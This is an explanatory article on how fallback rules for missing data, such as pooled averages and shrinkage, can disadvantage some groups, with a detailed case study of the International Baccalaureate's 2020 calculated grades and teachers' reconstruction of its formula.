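# Filling in missing school history with averages: how fallback rules in automated grading and other systems can disadvantage some groups

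## Missing data, fallback rules and who bears the error

A predictive system uses facts about a person or an institution to produce an estimate, such as an exam grade, an insurance premium or a risk of heart disease. The system may be a machine-learning model or a one-line formula. It needs a value for every input, but real records have gaps. A *fallback rule* is the instruction the system follows when an input is missing or based on too little data to use.

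Very often the fallback rule is to fill the gap with an average. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate (IB), a foundation that awards a school-leaving diploma in many countries, cancelled its exams and calculated grades partly from each school's past results. Where a school had no past results in a subject, the IB used a formula pooled from all schools taking that subject. Using an average can lower the marks of students in one region and give students in another region marks they would not have earned, even though it seems neutral. The size of the effect depends on how many of a group's members lack a record and how far they differ from the people whose records went into the average.

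### Why a system needs a rule at all

*The problem of missing data*, the opening of Stef van Buuren's textbook on imputation (estimating missing values from other data), uses the statistical language R to show how a missing value stops a calculation. The mean of 1, 2 and 4 is 2.33, but if the 4 is replaced with R's symbol for "not available", the mean becomes "not available" too. If R is told to skip the missing value, the result is 1.5, which is a correct mean of a different set of numbers. When van Buuren fits a regression to 153 days of air-quality measurements, R returns an error until the user lets it drop the incomplete days, and then it produces only 116 predictions. Other common packages (SPSS, SAS, Stata) drop incomplete rows by default, without an error message.

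A researcher who drops 37 days of data loses some precision and may get a biased result, but an exam board can't drop students with missing data, because it owes each of them a grade. It has to fill the gap with something, and if nobody has thought about what to use, that will be the software's default. This is probably common. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of machine-learning papers on clinical applications, in which 65% of the papers mentioned missing data, but fewer than 10% reported their assumptions about it and only 24% analysed how their handling of it affected their conclusions.

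### What a system can put in the gap

The simplest fallback is a fixed default value. The form at *Welcome to the QRISK®3-2018 risk calculator* lets users leave their postcode and cholesterol ratio blank, so QRISK3, a British calculator for the risk of heart attack and stroke, must substitute something for each. Its default for ethnicity is published. A machine-readable definition of the score from openEHR (2021), a foundation for health-record standards, has a single category for "white or not stated", so a patient who gives no ethnicity gets the same ethnicity term as a white patient. Such a default is accurate to the extent that people who leave the field blank resemble the people it describes.

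A pooled average fills gaps using data from everyone who has a record, rather than a convention, by taking either their average or an estimate from a fitted formula. *Ad-hoc solutions*, from the same textbook by van Buuren, tries both versions on the air-quality data. Filling the gaps in the ozone column with the mean cut the standard deviation from 33 to 28.7 and weakened the correlation between ozone and sunlight from 0.35 to 0.30. A regression formula uses whatever else is known, so two schools with no history but different coursework marks would get different estimates. But it inflated the correlation to 0.39, because every filled-in value lies exactly on the fitted line. Van Buuren considers regression probably the most dangerous of the simple methods, since the results look better than they are.

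A system can use the average of a narrower group, such as schools in the same region, instead of pooling everyone. This is often better for the region, as one would expect, but it can be worse under some realistic conditions, which are worked through below.

Another option is to record the absence itself. A "missing" flag marks the cases that have a gap, so the model can fit a separate adjustment for them. *TargetEncoder* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine-learning library, does something similar by treating a missing value as one more category. The flag keeps every case in the data and allows for the possibility that people with gaps are different. But it has a poor record as a general method, and according to *Ad-hoc solutions* it can severely bias regression estimates even when the gaps are few and purely accidental. It also needs past cases with the same gap and a known outcome,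 because the adjustment is fitted to them.

Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each gap, repeats the calculation with each, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. This suits research, where the published margin of error can include that spread, but a grade certificate shows only one grade. An exam board that averaged the results would again have a single estimate, though it would know which grades were mostly guesswork.

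Finally, an institution can decline to produce the number until it has better evidence. England's Department for Education did this with Progress 8, a school measure that compares pupils' exam results at 16 with their tests at 11. The age-11 tests were cancelled in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, so pupils who took their exams in 2025 and 2026 had no starting point. The University of Bristol's *Progress 8 cannot be calculated for 2025 and 2026* argues that any proxy was likely to be a poor substitute. Schools Week reported that the department looked at alternatives and settled on "no replacement", with the measure to return in 2026-27, when test data are available again. According to Whittaker (2023), in *DfE won’t publish primary progress data in 2024 or 2025*, the department had already decided to withhold progress data for primary schools, for lack of a "statistically robust alternative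 baseline". Refusing did fairly little harm here, because no pupil's future depended on the score and the department could go on publishing other measures. For a student holding a university offer, withholding a grade only works if somebody collects other evidence quickly, for instance by setting a late exam or reading the student's work.

### Why the data are missing

To judge a fallback rule, we need some idea of why the data are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, the statistician Donald Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing, and the standard classification goes back to that paper. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, also by van Buuren, explains the classification with the example of a faulty weighing scale. The school examples here are invented to match that one.

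- **Missing completely at random.** Every case has the same chance of being missing, as when the scale's batteries run out. Suppose an exam board's archive floods and destroys the records of a random tenth of its schools. The schools without records are then, on average, just like the others.
- **Missing at random.** The name is misleading. It means that the chance of being missing is equal *within* groups that the available data identify. The scale fails more often on soft surfaces, but someone has noted the surface. Suppose a qualification arrived recently in one region, so that most schools there have no history, but within the region the lack of history is unrelated to how students perform. An analyst who knows each school's region can correct for this.
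- **Missing not at random.** The chance of being missing depends on something nobody recorded, possibly the missing value itself, as when the scale fails on heavy objects. Suppose schools with poor results are the ones that decline to release them. The gap is then evidence about the value, but the released results give no way to measure how strong that evidence is.

Most simple fixes work properly only when data are missing completely at random, an assumption van Buuren considers often unrealistic. Jeanselme and colleagues point out that analysts can't distinguish data missing at random from data missing not at random using the observed data alone. They also have to know something about how the records came to exist.

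In medicine, at least, that history tends to differ by group. Jeanselme and colleagues describe patients with poor access to care, who have fewer tests on file. They also describe guidelines built around one group's symptoms. Women with heart failure may have fatigue where men more often report chest pain, so a guideline that starts from chest pain sends fewer women for further tests. Lastly, they describe clinicians who order a test only when they expect it to find something, so whether a result is missing depends on what it would have been. Official British guidance, NICE's *Cardiovascular disease prevention*, warns that risk scores are less accurate where doctors' records are incomplete, especially for vulnerable and underserved populations.

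### Shrinkage, and the school with no record

It would be unfair to the pooled average to call it a makeshift. It is the end point of a method with good theory behind it, which statisticians call *shrinkage*: moving an estimate that rests on few cases towards the average of all cases. For a school the formula is

estimate = w × school's own average + (1 − w) × pooled average, with w = n / (n + k)

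where n is the number of past results the school has and k is a constant. When n equals k, the school's own record and the pool count equally. With many more results than that, the school is judged almost wholly on its own record.

Actuaries set premiums this way. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, shows that expected squared error is smallest when k is the average variance within a single policyholder's results divided by the variance between policyholders' true averages. For schools, k is large if results within one school vary widely or if schools are much alike. In both cases, a few results from one school reveal little about how it differs from the rest. The chapter also covers policyholders with no history, for whom n = 0, so w = 0 and the estimate is the overall mean. A school with no history gets the pooled average for the same reason.

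Tate (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on Shrinkage Estimates of School and Teacher Effects*, gives a numerical example of ranking teachers by their classes' test scores. The overall mean is 500, and the variance between teachers is a tenth of the variance within classes, so k is 10. A class of 10 students therefore gets a weight of 0.5 and a class of 40 gets 0.8. If one teacher's 10 students average 545 and another's 40 students average 530, their shrunk scores are 522 and 524, which reverses their order. Below the mean, shrinkage raises a weak result from a small class more than a weak result from a large one.

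The same formula is standard in current software. scikit-learn's target encoder replaces a category, such as a school's name, with the average of past outcomes for that category, shrunk toward the overall mean. A category absent from the training data gets the overall mean itself. A developer may therefore assign the overall mean to new schools without having considered how to treat them.

People accept an estimate that partly ignores a school's own results because it is usually more accurate than one based on those results alone. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a textbook chapter by Bradley Efron and Trevor Hastie, gives the classic illustration. It uses the first 90 at-bats of 18 baseball players in 1970 to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. Predicting from each player's own early average gives a total squared error of 0.0425, and shrinking the averages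 towards the group mean reduces it to 0.0218. Ignoring individual records and predicting the same average for all 18 players gives 0.0266, still far below the error from using their own records. This third figure matters more for fallback rules, because it suggests that if a school has very few past results, the pooled average may well be a better guess than those results.

Shrinkage deliberately introduces bias. Tate explains that a common mean is too high for every teacher whose true value lies below it and too low for every teacher above it. When Efron and Hastie simulated the early season 1,000 times, shrinkage again had much lower total error, but it did worse for 4 of the 18 players, the two best and the two worst. All 1,000 shrunk estimates for Roberto Clemente fell below his true average of 0.346. They remark that a baseball fan would have known Clemente had led the league in earlier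 years and would not have pooled him with 17 ordinary hitters. Their partial remedy is to cap how far shrinkage can move an estimate from the player's own average. The cap can't be applied to a school with no history, because the school has no average of its own, so its estimate is pulled all the way to the mean.

One error like Clemente's is tolerable for most purposes. Errors matter more when the cases far from the mean share a region or a social class, because the estimates for that group are then all wrong in the same direction. Shrinkage also moves imprecise estimates the most. *Shrinkage of Value-Added Estimates*, a working paper for the public schools of Washington, DC, reports that teachers of students with low prior achievement and free school lunches tend to have less precise estimates than other teachers. Shrinkage therefore lowers the estimate of a very good teacher of such students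 more than it would for other teachers, and raises the estimate of a bad one more.

### Two regions

In an invented example, an exam board adds an adjustment to each student's coursework mark to reflect how students at that school usually do in the final exam. Of its past candidates, 80% were in region A, where the true adjustment is +1 mark, and 20% were in region B, where it is +6, perhaps because teachers there mark coursework severely. The board gives any school with no history the pooled average, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 marks.

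| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of past candidates | 80% | 20% |
| True adjustment | +1 | +6 |
| Adjustment for a new school | +2 | +2 |
| Signed error (estimate minus true value) | +1 | −4 |

A student at a new school in A gains 1 mark. A student at a new school in B loses 4.

The board could check its rule carefully and still miss this. If students at new schools are split 80:20 between the regions, like past candidates, the rule is unbiased overall because the signed errors cancel exactly: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. It also has the smallest average squared error, the usual criterion, of any single number: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4, against 8 with no adjustment. Using average *absolute* error instead would make region B worse off. The best single number would then be +1, the value for the majority, and a new school in B would lose 5 marks instead of 4.

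Having more past results does help schools in region B. With k = 10, a school there with 10 past results can expect an estimate halfway between +6 and +2, a loss of 2 marks. With 40 past results, the expected loss is 0.8 marks.

The example does not depend on why the new schools have no record. If their records had instead been lost in the flooded archive, completely at random and in equal proportion in both regions, each affected school in B would still lose 4 marks. When data are missing in this way, the pooled average is right for the missing schools taken together, but not necessarily for any one region.

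### The loss rule

For a whole region, including the schools that do have records, the calculation is

average loss = share of the group with missing data × (group's true value − pooled average)

Suppose 50% of candidates in region B attend schools with no history, but only 10% in region A do. Candidates in region B lose an average of 0.5 × 4 = 2 marks. In region A the average loss is 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 marks, which is a small gain. The rule assumes that schools with records get the right adjustment, and that the "true value" is the one for the members whose data are missing. The signs reverse when a higher number is worse for the person, as with an insurance premium.

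Versions of this simple accounting appear elsewhere in statistics. *Ad-hoc solutions* cites a result of Roderick Little and Donald Rubin that when incomplete cases are dropped, the bias in the resulting mean grows with the proportion missing and with the difference between the observed and missing cases. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a similar approach for decisions where the outcome is known only for the people accepted, and a model fills in outcomes for those rejected. It splits the measured gap between groups using each group's rejection rate (its share of unobserved cases) and the model's average signed error on that group's rejected members.

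Because the rule is a product, low *coverage* (the share of a group for which the system holds the data it needs) does not by itself raise or lower the group's average result. If the true adjustment were +2 in both regions, neither would lose anything on average, even if B had records for half its candidates and A for nine-tenths. A poorly covered group can also gain. If the regions' original true values were swapped and the pooled average stayed at +2, students at new schools in B would gain a mark. Showing that a fallback hurt a region therefore requires evidence about both factors, and the second is much harder to get because it concerns values that are by definition missing.

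Even when the average loss is zero, the errors for individual schools can be large. Suppose the schools in B average +2 but range from −2 to +6. The pooled average is then unbiased for B but wrong by up to 4 marks for individual schools, and a region where half the candidates depend on it has far more of these errors than a region where a tenth do. Because of these errors, some students gain places they would not otherwise have won, while others lose out. In June 2020, before the IB's results came out, *160k+ high school students will only graduate if a statistical model allows* objected to the IB's plan to use extra data only "where it is available", because this would make predictions more accurate for some schools than for others. According to *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (2023), a machine-learning model trained on filled-in data performs worse, especially for groups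 with more data missing.

In the two-region example, giving new schools in B the regional average of +6 works if they resemble the established schools there. But suppose the established schools are old and selective, and the true adjustment at the new ones is only +3. The regional average is then 3 marks too high for the schools it was supposed to help, while the pooled average of +2 is only 1 mark too low. Jeanselme and colleagues prove the general result for medical records, that a group's average can be less accurate than the whole population's. In one of their examples, clinicians record weights in a group only for underweight patients, so the group's recorded average is far too low for everyone else in it, and the population average can be closer. Which average is better depends on the correlation between the value and whether anyone recorded it, and nobody can compute that correlation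 from the recorded values.

### Disparate impact

Neither the pooled average nor the board's formula mentions region B. A rule has a *disparate impact* when it gives a group a markedly worse outcome without mentioning that group. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) measures this as the rate of favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the advantaged group. A ratio of 1 means parity, and anything lower means a disadvantage. If 45% of students in B and 60% in A got the grade they needed, the ratio would be 0.75.

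This ratio compares outcomes between groups, whereas the loss rule compares a group's estimates with the truth about that group. If students in B were stronger candidates than students in A, they could reach the required grade equally often, for a ratio of 1, and still be 4 marks short of what they would have earned. A ratio of 0.75 could also reflect real differences in attainment that the exam would have shown. The two measures are even easier to confuse when filled-in data stand in for true outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* warns that an algorithm set to reduce the measured gap may do so by exploiting errors in the filled-in values, without reducing the real gap. Courts and regulators have their own legal tests of disparate impact, but to find the signed error an auditor needs cases where the truth is known. A *masking test* provides these by hiding real records, applying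 the fallback rule and comparing its estimates with the hidden values.

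## How the International Baccalaureate graded schools with no history in 2020

The IB's Diploma Programme covers the last two years of school. A student takes six subjects, some at Higher Level and some at Standard Level, and gets a grade from 1 to 7 in each. The six grades give up to 42 points, and a research essay and a course in the theory of knowledge can add up to 3 more, for a maximum of 45 (IB Schools Australasia, *November 2020 IB results released*, 2021). Many universities make their offers conditional on the result, so a single grade can decide whether a student gets a place.

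In March 2020 the International Baccalaureate (IB) cancelled its May exams because of the pandemic. This affected every subject except the research essay, the theory of knowledge course and the arts other than music. Exams normally supply most of the grade in the affected subjects; in the sciences, coursework counts for only 20%. About 170,000 candidates at 3,020 schools were waiting for results, according to the IB's *The IB Diploma Programme Final Statistical Bulletin, May 2020 Assessment Session* (2020).

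### Three inputs in place of an exam

The International Baccalaureate's July statement, *Awarding May 2020 results further information* (2020), lists three inputs that replaced the exams. The first was coursework. Teachers normally mark it and IB examiners check a sample from each school, but in 2020 examiners marked all of it, more than 920,000 pieces according to the IB's *IB update on May 2020 Diploma Programme and Career-related Programme results* (2020). The second was the *predicted grade*, the final grade a teacher expects a student to achieve. Schools send these in every year, but they don't usually count towards the result. The third was the *school factor*, an adjustment that the IB worked out separately for each subject and level at each school and applied equally to every student there.

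In a letter to schools that spring, *IB Assessment for May 2020 examination session during COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), the International Baccalaureate argued against simply awarding predicted grades, mainly because teachers often got them wrong. Final grades had differed from predictions by at least one grade in 55% of cases. The July statement repeats this figure as a fact about "a normal session", but the letter gives it as an average for 2010 to 2015, so even the newest results were five years old.

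The figure also supports a school factor less than it seems to, because it counts how often teachers' predictions were wrong, not whether they were too high or too low. A school factor moves a whole class up or down by the same amount, so it can correct for a teacher who is regularly half a grade too generous, but not for one who is too generous to half the class and too harsh to the other half. The International Baccalaureate's *May 2020 Diploma Programme and Career-related Programme Results Adjustment FAQ* (2020), published in August, gives better evidence of generosity. It reports that the number of predicted 7s rose by 35.4% in 2020. But a factor computed from earlier years can't account for a new rise in generosity either. The IB could offset the increase by moving the grade boundaries, but that would lower grades at cautious schools as well as generous ones.

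The IB also wanted the 2020 qualification to be worth the same as in other years. It promised that overall outcomes would be similar to those of May 2019, unless there was clear evidence that the students as a whole were different.

### What the school factor measured

According to the July statement, the factor reflected how accurate a school's predicted grades had been and whether its students tended to do better or worse in exams than in coursework. In August the International Baccalaureate added that it had used only these relationships, not the performance of earlier students as such.

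Critics generally understood it differently. Human Rights Watch wrote that relying on past trends risked being unfair to high performers in historically low-performing schools. The legal commentators O'Hare and Amparbeng wrote in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures* that a good student would get a lower score at a school that had not had high scorers before. By the IB's account, this would not necessarily happen. A school where teachers predicted 6s and students got 6s would have the same factor as one where teachers predicted 4s and students got 4s, if exam marks were in line with coursework at both. The second school's record would not lower a strong student's grade, provided the teacher was willing to predict a high one.

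This disagreement matters a lot for a school with no record. If the factor measured past results, filling it in from a pool would mean assuming that the new school's students were average. If it measured the two relationships, using the pool would mean assuming that the school's teachers were average predictors and that its students had the average gap between coursework and exams.

O'Hare and Amparbeng note that the IB did not disclose how it weighted the three inputs. The IB insisted it had used "an IB awarding model, not a computer-based algorithm". Within weeks, two teachers had reproduced the marks in a spreadsheet.

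### The teachers' reconstruction

One of them taught chemistry at Li Po Chun United World College in Hong Kong and had more than 50 final-year students. The other goes by the initials DH. *How M20 IB grades were calculated* (2020) sets out what they found ("M20" is shorthand for the May 2020 session):

scaled mark = X × predicted grade % + Y × coursework % + Z

The scaled mark is a number out of 100, which the IB converts to a grade from 1 to 7 using grade boundaries for each subject. The teachers calculated the two percentages by dividing the predicted grade by 7 and the coursework mark by its maximum. The weights X and Y were the same for every student taking a subject at the same level in the same exam time zone (the IB divides the world into zones for its exams). Z is a constant, fixed for each school, subject and level.

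For Higher Level chemistry at the Hong Kong school, X was 0.522, Y was 0.325 and Z was +7.2 points. Take a student with a predicted grade of 5, which is 71.4%, and a coursework mark of 12 out of 24, which is 50%:

0.522 × 71.4 + 0.325 × 50 + 7.2 = 37.3 + 16.3 + 7.2 ≈ 61

In this subject and time zone, a score of 61 earned a grade 4, one below the teacher's prediction. Grade boundaries varied so widely that the same score earned a 7 in Standard Level physics in the Americas. In the chemistry formula, each additional predicted grade added about 7.5 points, and each additional coursework mark added about 1.4. Grade boundaries are often about 10 points apart, so a prediction one grade higher raised the student's score by roughly three-quarters of a grade.

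The Hong Kong teacher found these numbers by using Excel's Solver tool to search for the values of X, Y and Z that gave the smallest error, given each student's predicted grade, coursework mark and scaled mark. The error was zero for every student. Without Z, the formula was off by 3 to 5 points for individual students. *Reverse-engineering the M20 IB "Algorithm"* (2020), an earlier version of the article, adds that the fit was perfect only when Higher Level and Standard Level were treated separately. For Standard Level chemistry, X was 0.491, Y was 0.310 and Z was +9.3. DH then tried the formula on his own chemistry students and got every mark right by changing only Z. This is the best evidence that schools shared X and Y and differed only in Z.

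Coursework had a weight of 0.25 in mathematics, about 0.3 in the sciences, 0.38 in economics and 0.4 in English B, a course for students learning the language. Predicted grades had less weight in subjects where coursework had more.

At DH's school, Z was +6.75 in chemistry and −6.56 in physics. The Hong Kong teacher doubted that the physics figure reflected a history of wild over-prediction by the school's teachers. The school is academically elite, and its past results in the two sciences were probably similar. The chemistry constants at the two schools were also less than half a point apart (+7.2 and +6.75), while the two subjects at DH's school were more than 13 points apart. So a large part of Z seems to depend on the subject and not the school. If that's right, a pool would help schools with no history, because it can supply the part of Z that all schools share. But this compares only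 two schools, both with large classes.

The teachers could only guess how many years of results the IB had used. It seemed to have used only 2019 for large classes and several earlier years for small schools. DH guessed that the IB had added years until it reached more than 30 students. If so, most schools would have needed more than one year, because the average school had 29 full Diploma candidates in 2020, spread over many subjects at two levels. A class of 8 would need four years of results to pass 30.

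A rule of this kind would not be shrinkage, and it doesn't specify how the IB treated a school with, say, 12 past results in total. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, summarising an article by Tom Simonite in Wired, describes a model that used other schools' information where enrolment was small. If so, the fallback covered schools with few past results as well as those with none. According to the same summary, the IB defended the model by saying that it made a bespoke equation for each school.

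### What the perfect fit establishes

The perfect fit to more than 50 students, at two levels, is strong evidence that the IB's scaled mark for those classes was a weighted sum of the predicted grade and the coursework mark, plus a constant. A perfect fit to a tiny class would mean very little, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can match almost any three students exactly. The same kind of formula also worked on the teachers and their collaborators' data from biology, economics, English B and mathematics.

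The fit does not reveal what went into the constant. As the Hong Kong teacher points out, a constant of 10 fits exactly as well as 7 plus 3, and those two numbers could stand for quite different things. DH proposed a version that happens to match the IB's own description of the school factor. For chemistry it is

scaled mark = 0.325 × (coursework % + A) + 0.675 × (10 × (predicted grade + B) + 15)

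Here A is the school's past average scaled mark minus its past average coursework percentage. B is its past average final grade minus its past average predicted grade, which measures how accurate its predictions were. Past achievement enters the formula only through these two differences. A and B are the same for every student in the class, so they add up to a constant, and nobody can separate them using one year's marks.

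(DH's numbers need a small correction. One predicted grade is worth about 6.8 points in his version and 7.5 in the formula that fits, so the 10 should be nearer 11. This doesn't affect the idea.)

The same article also claims that attending a historically higher-achieving school raised a student's mark, probably by 2 or 3 points, or a fifth of a grade. That would make sense if Z contained past results, but it is hard to reconcile with the IB's August description. A perfect fit is equally compatible with both accounts of Z. Reproducing a formula exactly also provides no evidence that students would have earned those grades in an exam.

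The reconstruction provides no direct evidence on schools with no past results. The Hong Kong teacher compared the IB's handling of them to pulling rabbits out of hats "where there wasn't even a hat", and was curious how the IB had done it.

### The pooled formula

The IB had announced its rule in the spring letter. For schools with no historic data, it would use "a formula based on the pooled information from every school taking that subject", with coursework marks and predicted grades as the inputs. The letter doesn't explain the rule further.

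For students at new schools, the IB used a relationship between marks pooled across schools. In chemistry, for example, the formula roughly estimated a student's final mark from their coursework mark and predicted grade, based on the results of all the students who had taken the subject. Students at a new school still got different grades if their own work and predictions differed, rather than all receiving the world average grade, which was 4.67 across all subjects when results came out in July. Human Rights Watch wrote that the IB had adjusted these students' grades "to fit the past performance of students from other schools", which is accurate only in the sense that the IB used other schools' results to estimate the relationship between marks.

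In the reconstruction, a new school can use the same X and Y as other schools and lacks only Z. Suppose the pooled Z for Higher Level chemistry were +5 (an invented figure). At a new school, the student from the earlier example would get about 59, and a classmate with a predicted grade of 7 and 20 out of 24 for coursework would get about 84. The gap of roughly 26 points would be the same at any other school in the zone. If +5 is the wrong constant for this school, every mark in the class is wrong by the same amount.

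DH's version makes it possible to estimate how many points students could lose this way. Suppose teachers at established schools over-predict by half a grade on average, so the pooled B is −0.5, but teachers at one new school predict accurately, so its true B is 0. The fallback would then lower every student's mark there by 0.675 × 10 × 0.5 = 3.4 points. With boundaries 10 points apart, about a third of the class would drop a grade. If this happened in all six subjects, the average student would lose about 2 of the 45 diploma points.

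The error could just as easily help students at a new school. Teachers who are new to the IB may not yet know its standards, and if they predict a full grade too high while the correction based on the pool removes only half of that, their students gain 3.4 points each. The outcome depends on how the new school's predictions and coursework compare with those in the pool. O'Hare and Amparbeng suggest that schools with a longer history could end up with higher averages than newer ones, but the IB's description doesn't imply that this follows from the length of the record alone.

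The IB had the data to test its fallback rule in advance by withholding the histories of some established schools (a masking test). *IB results 'scandal'* (Lough, 2020), a report for the education magazine Tes, quotes the IB as saying that it had checked its process against the last five years of results. That check would test the main model, but it would test the fallback only if the IB also withheld some schools' histories, which the IB did not mention doing.

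Some subjects had very few candidates even worldwide. In May 2020, Literature in Lao at Standard Level and the course on the modern history of Kazakhstan had 10 each. A formula fitted to so few people would depend heavily on each of them, unless the IB combined data from many years or several subjects. Further Mathematics had no coursework for examiners to mark, so the formula described in the letter lacked one of its two inputs.

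Appeals were not well designed to catch an error in the pooled formula either. According to Tes (2020), one criterion for reviewing an individual grade was whether it was in line with the grades of 2019 students with similar coursework marks and predicted grades. If those students came from all schools, the check would compare a new school's student with much the same people whose results had produced the formula, so a grade could easily pass and still be wrong for that school.

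### One pool or several

The phrase "every school taking that subject" literally means every such school in the world, but the reconstruction makes this reading less certain. X and Y were constant within an exam time zone, as would be expected if the IB had fitted its formula separately for each zone. It would then also make sense to give a new school the average of its own zone. O'Hare and Amparbeng add that the IB had indicated it would adjust scores for students in different time zones.

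But the teachers could not test whether the weights differed between zones, because all the datasets they listed came from the Hong Kong school's zone. They were still asking colleagues in the Americas for science results. The grade boundaries did differ. In an example from the earlier version of the article, a Higher Level chemistry student with a predicted grade of 5 and 10 out of 24 for coursework gets 58 points. That was a 4 in the Hong Kong school's zone but would have been a 5 in the Americas. The teacher objected that boundaries vary because some exam papers are harder than others, and in 2020 nobody sat the papers. An adjustment by time zone could therefore refer to the boundaries, the weights, the pool or some combination. The IB did not disclose which schools were in the pool for a given new school.

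A worldwide pool would lean towards the Americas, though how far depends on what the IB counted. The final bulletin gives these regional shares for May 2020:

| | Americas | Africa, Europe and Middle East | Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| Schools | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Diplomas awarded | 42% | 36% | 22% |

The Americas have two-thirds of the candidates but well under half the diplomas, presumably because many students there take single courses rather than the whole programme. If the IB fitted the formula to individual students, the prediction habits of teachers in the Americas would dominate it in many subjects, though they would matter less if each school had equal weight. Their greater influence would do no harm if teachers everywhere over-predicted by the same amount. But if teachers in Asia, say, were more cautious than teachers in the Americas, new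 schools in Asia would lose marks under a worldwide pool, like the new schools in region B of the two-region example.

A separate pool for each zone would fix that only if the new schools resembled the older ones in their zone. The zones are also so large that a school in one country could get a formula fitted mostly to schools on another continent.

### How many schools had no history

The figure usually cited for this problem is 94. Human Rights Watch wrote in August 2020 that 94 schools new to the IB had lacked sufficient data, but it did not explain how it arrived at the count. The number of schools entering candidates rose from 2,926 in May 2019 to 3,020 in May 2020, an increase of exactly 94. The International Baccalaureate's *The IB Diploma Programme Provisional Statistical Bulletin, May 2020 Examination Session* (2020), dated 8 July, already included both totals. The match may be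 a coincidence, but it seems more likely that the 94 is this difference.

If so, the figure is the number of schools that joined minus the number that left, not a count of new schools. If 40 schools left after 2019, for example, 134 must have joined. Some of those may not have been new either, since a school that entered no students in May 2019 but returned in 2020 would add to the total while having older results on file.

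A bigger difficulty is that the IB calculated the factor separately for each subject and level, so an established school could lack a history in some subjects. A school that first entered students for economics in 2020 had no economics record, even if it had years of chemistry results.

A school could be among the 2,926 and still have almost no history. The IB lets students finish one or two Standard Level subjects at the end of their first year, and calls these students "anticipated" candidates. A school that started teaching the Diploma in 2018 might have entered a handful of them in May 2019. It would then have had no record in any Higher Level subject when its first full class was graded in 2020.

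For these reasons, the IB almost certainly needed the pooled formula more than 94 times. A Diploma student takes six subjects, so 94 new schools with full Diploma classes would be missing at least 564 subject records, not counting new subjects at old schools. The number of students involved was probably small. At the average size of 56 candidates each, the 94 schools would have had about 5,300 candidates, or 3% of the total, and new schools are likely to be smaller than average.

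The figure could be low worldwide but high in some regions. Applying the loss rule to a region requires the share of its candidates who were in classes with no history, and neither the 94 nor the difference between the two yearly totals can be broken down by region. New schools could be spread evenly or concentrated in a few countries where the Diploma was expanding fast.

New schools join the IB every year, so the problem of missing history continued after 2020. In 2021 the IB offered a non-examination route for schools that could not hold exams. According to the International Baccalaureate's *The IB Diploma Programme Provisional Statistical Bulletin, November 2021 Assessment Session* (2021), this route again used coursework, predicted grades and the way the two usually related to final grades at each school. Under later guidance, the International Baccalaureate's *Predicted grade quality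 assurance*, the IB now gives each school a distribution of predicted grades for each subject, based on its students' past results, and may ask for evidence if teachers exceed it. Past achievement, which the IB said it had kept out of the 2020 factor, therefore now affects the predictions. The guidance has no instruction for schools without past results on which to base a distribution.

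## What happened to the 2020 International Baccalaureate grades, and what is known about who lost

The IB released its calculated grades on 5 July 2020, and overall they were slightly higher than the previous year's exam grades. The average diploma score was 29.90 points out of 45 (*Over 174,355 students around the world receive IB results*, 2020), up from 29.62 in 2019, and the pass rate rose from 77.16% to 78.75% (Lough, *IB results day 2020*, 2020). Most complaints were about grades that were lower than teachers had predicted.

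The International Baccalaureate had promised overall results close to those of 2019, but it said teachers had predicted 17.5% more 6s and 7s than before. No formula could have both kept that promise and confirmed the predictions, so some disappointment was unavoidable. Only 141 candidates had the full 45 points in its provisional bulletin, compared with between 201 and 278 in each of the four previous years. This may be because a formula that estimates marks from noisy evidence tends to give fewer extreme results than exams do.

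One of the students who complained was Sigurd Salvesen in Norway, who got 30 points and needed 34 for a place at the University of Edinburgh. He told Asher-Schapiro, a reporter for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, that he feared the algorithm had marked him down for his school's poor past results. The IB later denied using past results in that way, and his total alone can't show whether it did. In its *Request for information regarding the assessment and awarding model* (2020), the Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research told the IB that many distressed graduates and parents had written to the ministry, and asked the IB to explain how the grading differed from other years.

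On 14 July the IB opened a free review service for schools to submit evidence that a student's or a whole class's results were out of line with their performance. According to the IB, about 700 of the 3,020 schools, nearly a quarter, had used it by the deadline of 14 August. This suggests that discontent went well beyond a few schools. But a school would ask for a review only if it thought its grades were too low, and the IB did not say how many of the 700 were new schools.

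### The adjustment of 17 August

Three days after the deadline, the IB raised grades at all schools, including those that had not asked for a review. If a student's predicted grade was no more than one below their coursework grade, the final grade in that subject rose to the coursework grade, and no grade fell. In subjects with several pieces of coursework, the IB averaged the coursework grades and rounded halves upwards.

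The first three rows below are the IB's own examples. The fourth is invented, to show a case that the rule excludes.

| Predicted grade | Coursework grade | July grade | Revised grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The student in the third row received a higher grade than the teacher had predicted. The student in the fourth row had the same coursework and July grades but finished two grades lower because the teacher's prediction was one grade lower.

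The IB still refused to award the predicted grades, saying that predictions had been inaccurate in the past and had risen sharply in 2020. If it had awarded them, a student with a generous teacher would have beaten an equally good student with a cautious one. This seems a strong argument against using predictions, but it does little to justify the July grades, because the IB also had coursework that its own examiners had marked. Under the August rule, a generous prediction could only help a student qualify for the increase, not lift them above their coursework grade.

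For students at schools with no history, the August rule kept the pooled formula but made the coursework grade a minimum. Suppose one of these students had a predicted grade of 6 and a coursework grade of 5, and would have got a 6 if the IB had known how the school's predictions and coursework usually related to its exam results. If the pooled formula gave a 4 in July, the rule raised it to a 5, which recovered half the loss. If the formula gave a 5, the rule changed nothing. The students still left short were those who would have done better in the exam than in their coursework. Students whom the formula had favoured kept their higher grades.

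### How much the grades rose

The usual measure of the adjustment is the increase in the average diploma score from 29.90, in the July announcement, to 31.34, in the International Baccalaureate's final bulletin. The provisional bulletin, dated three days after the announcement, lists the earlier average as 29.92.

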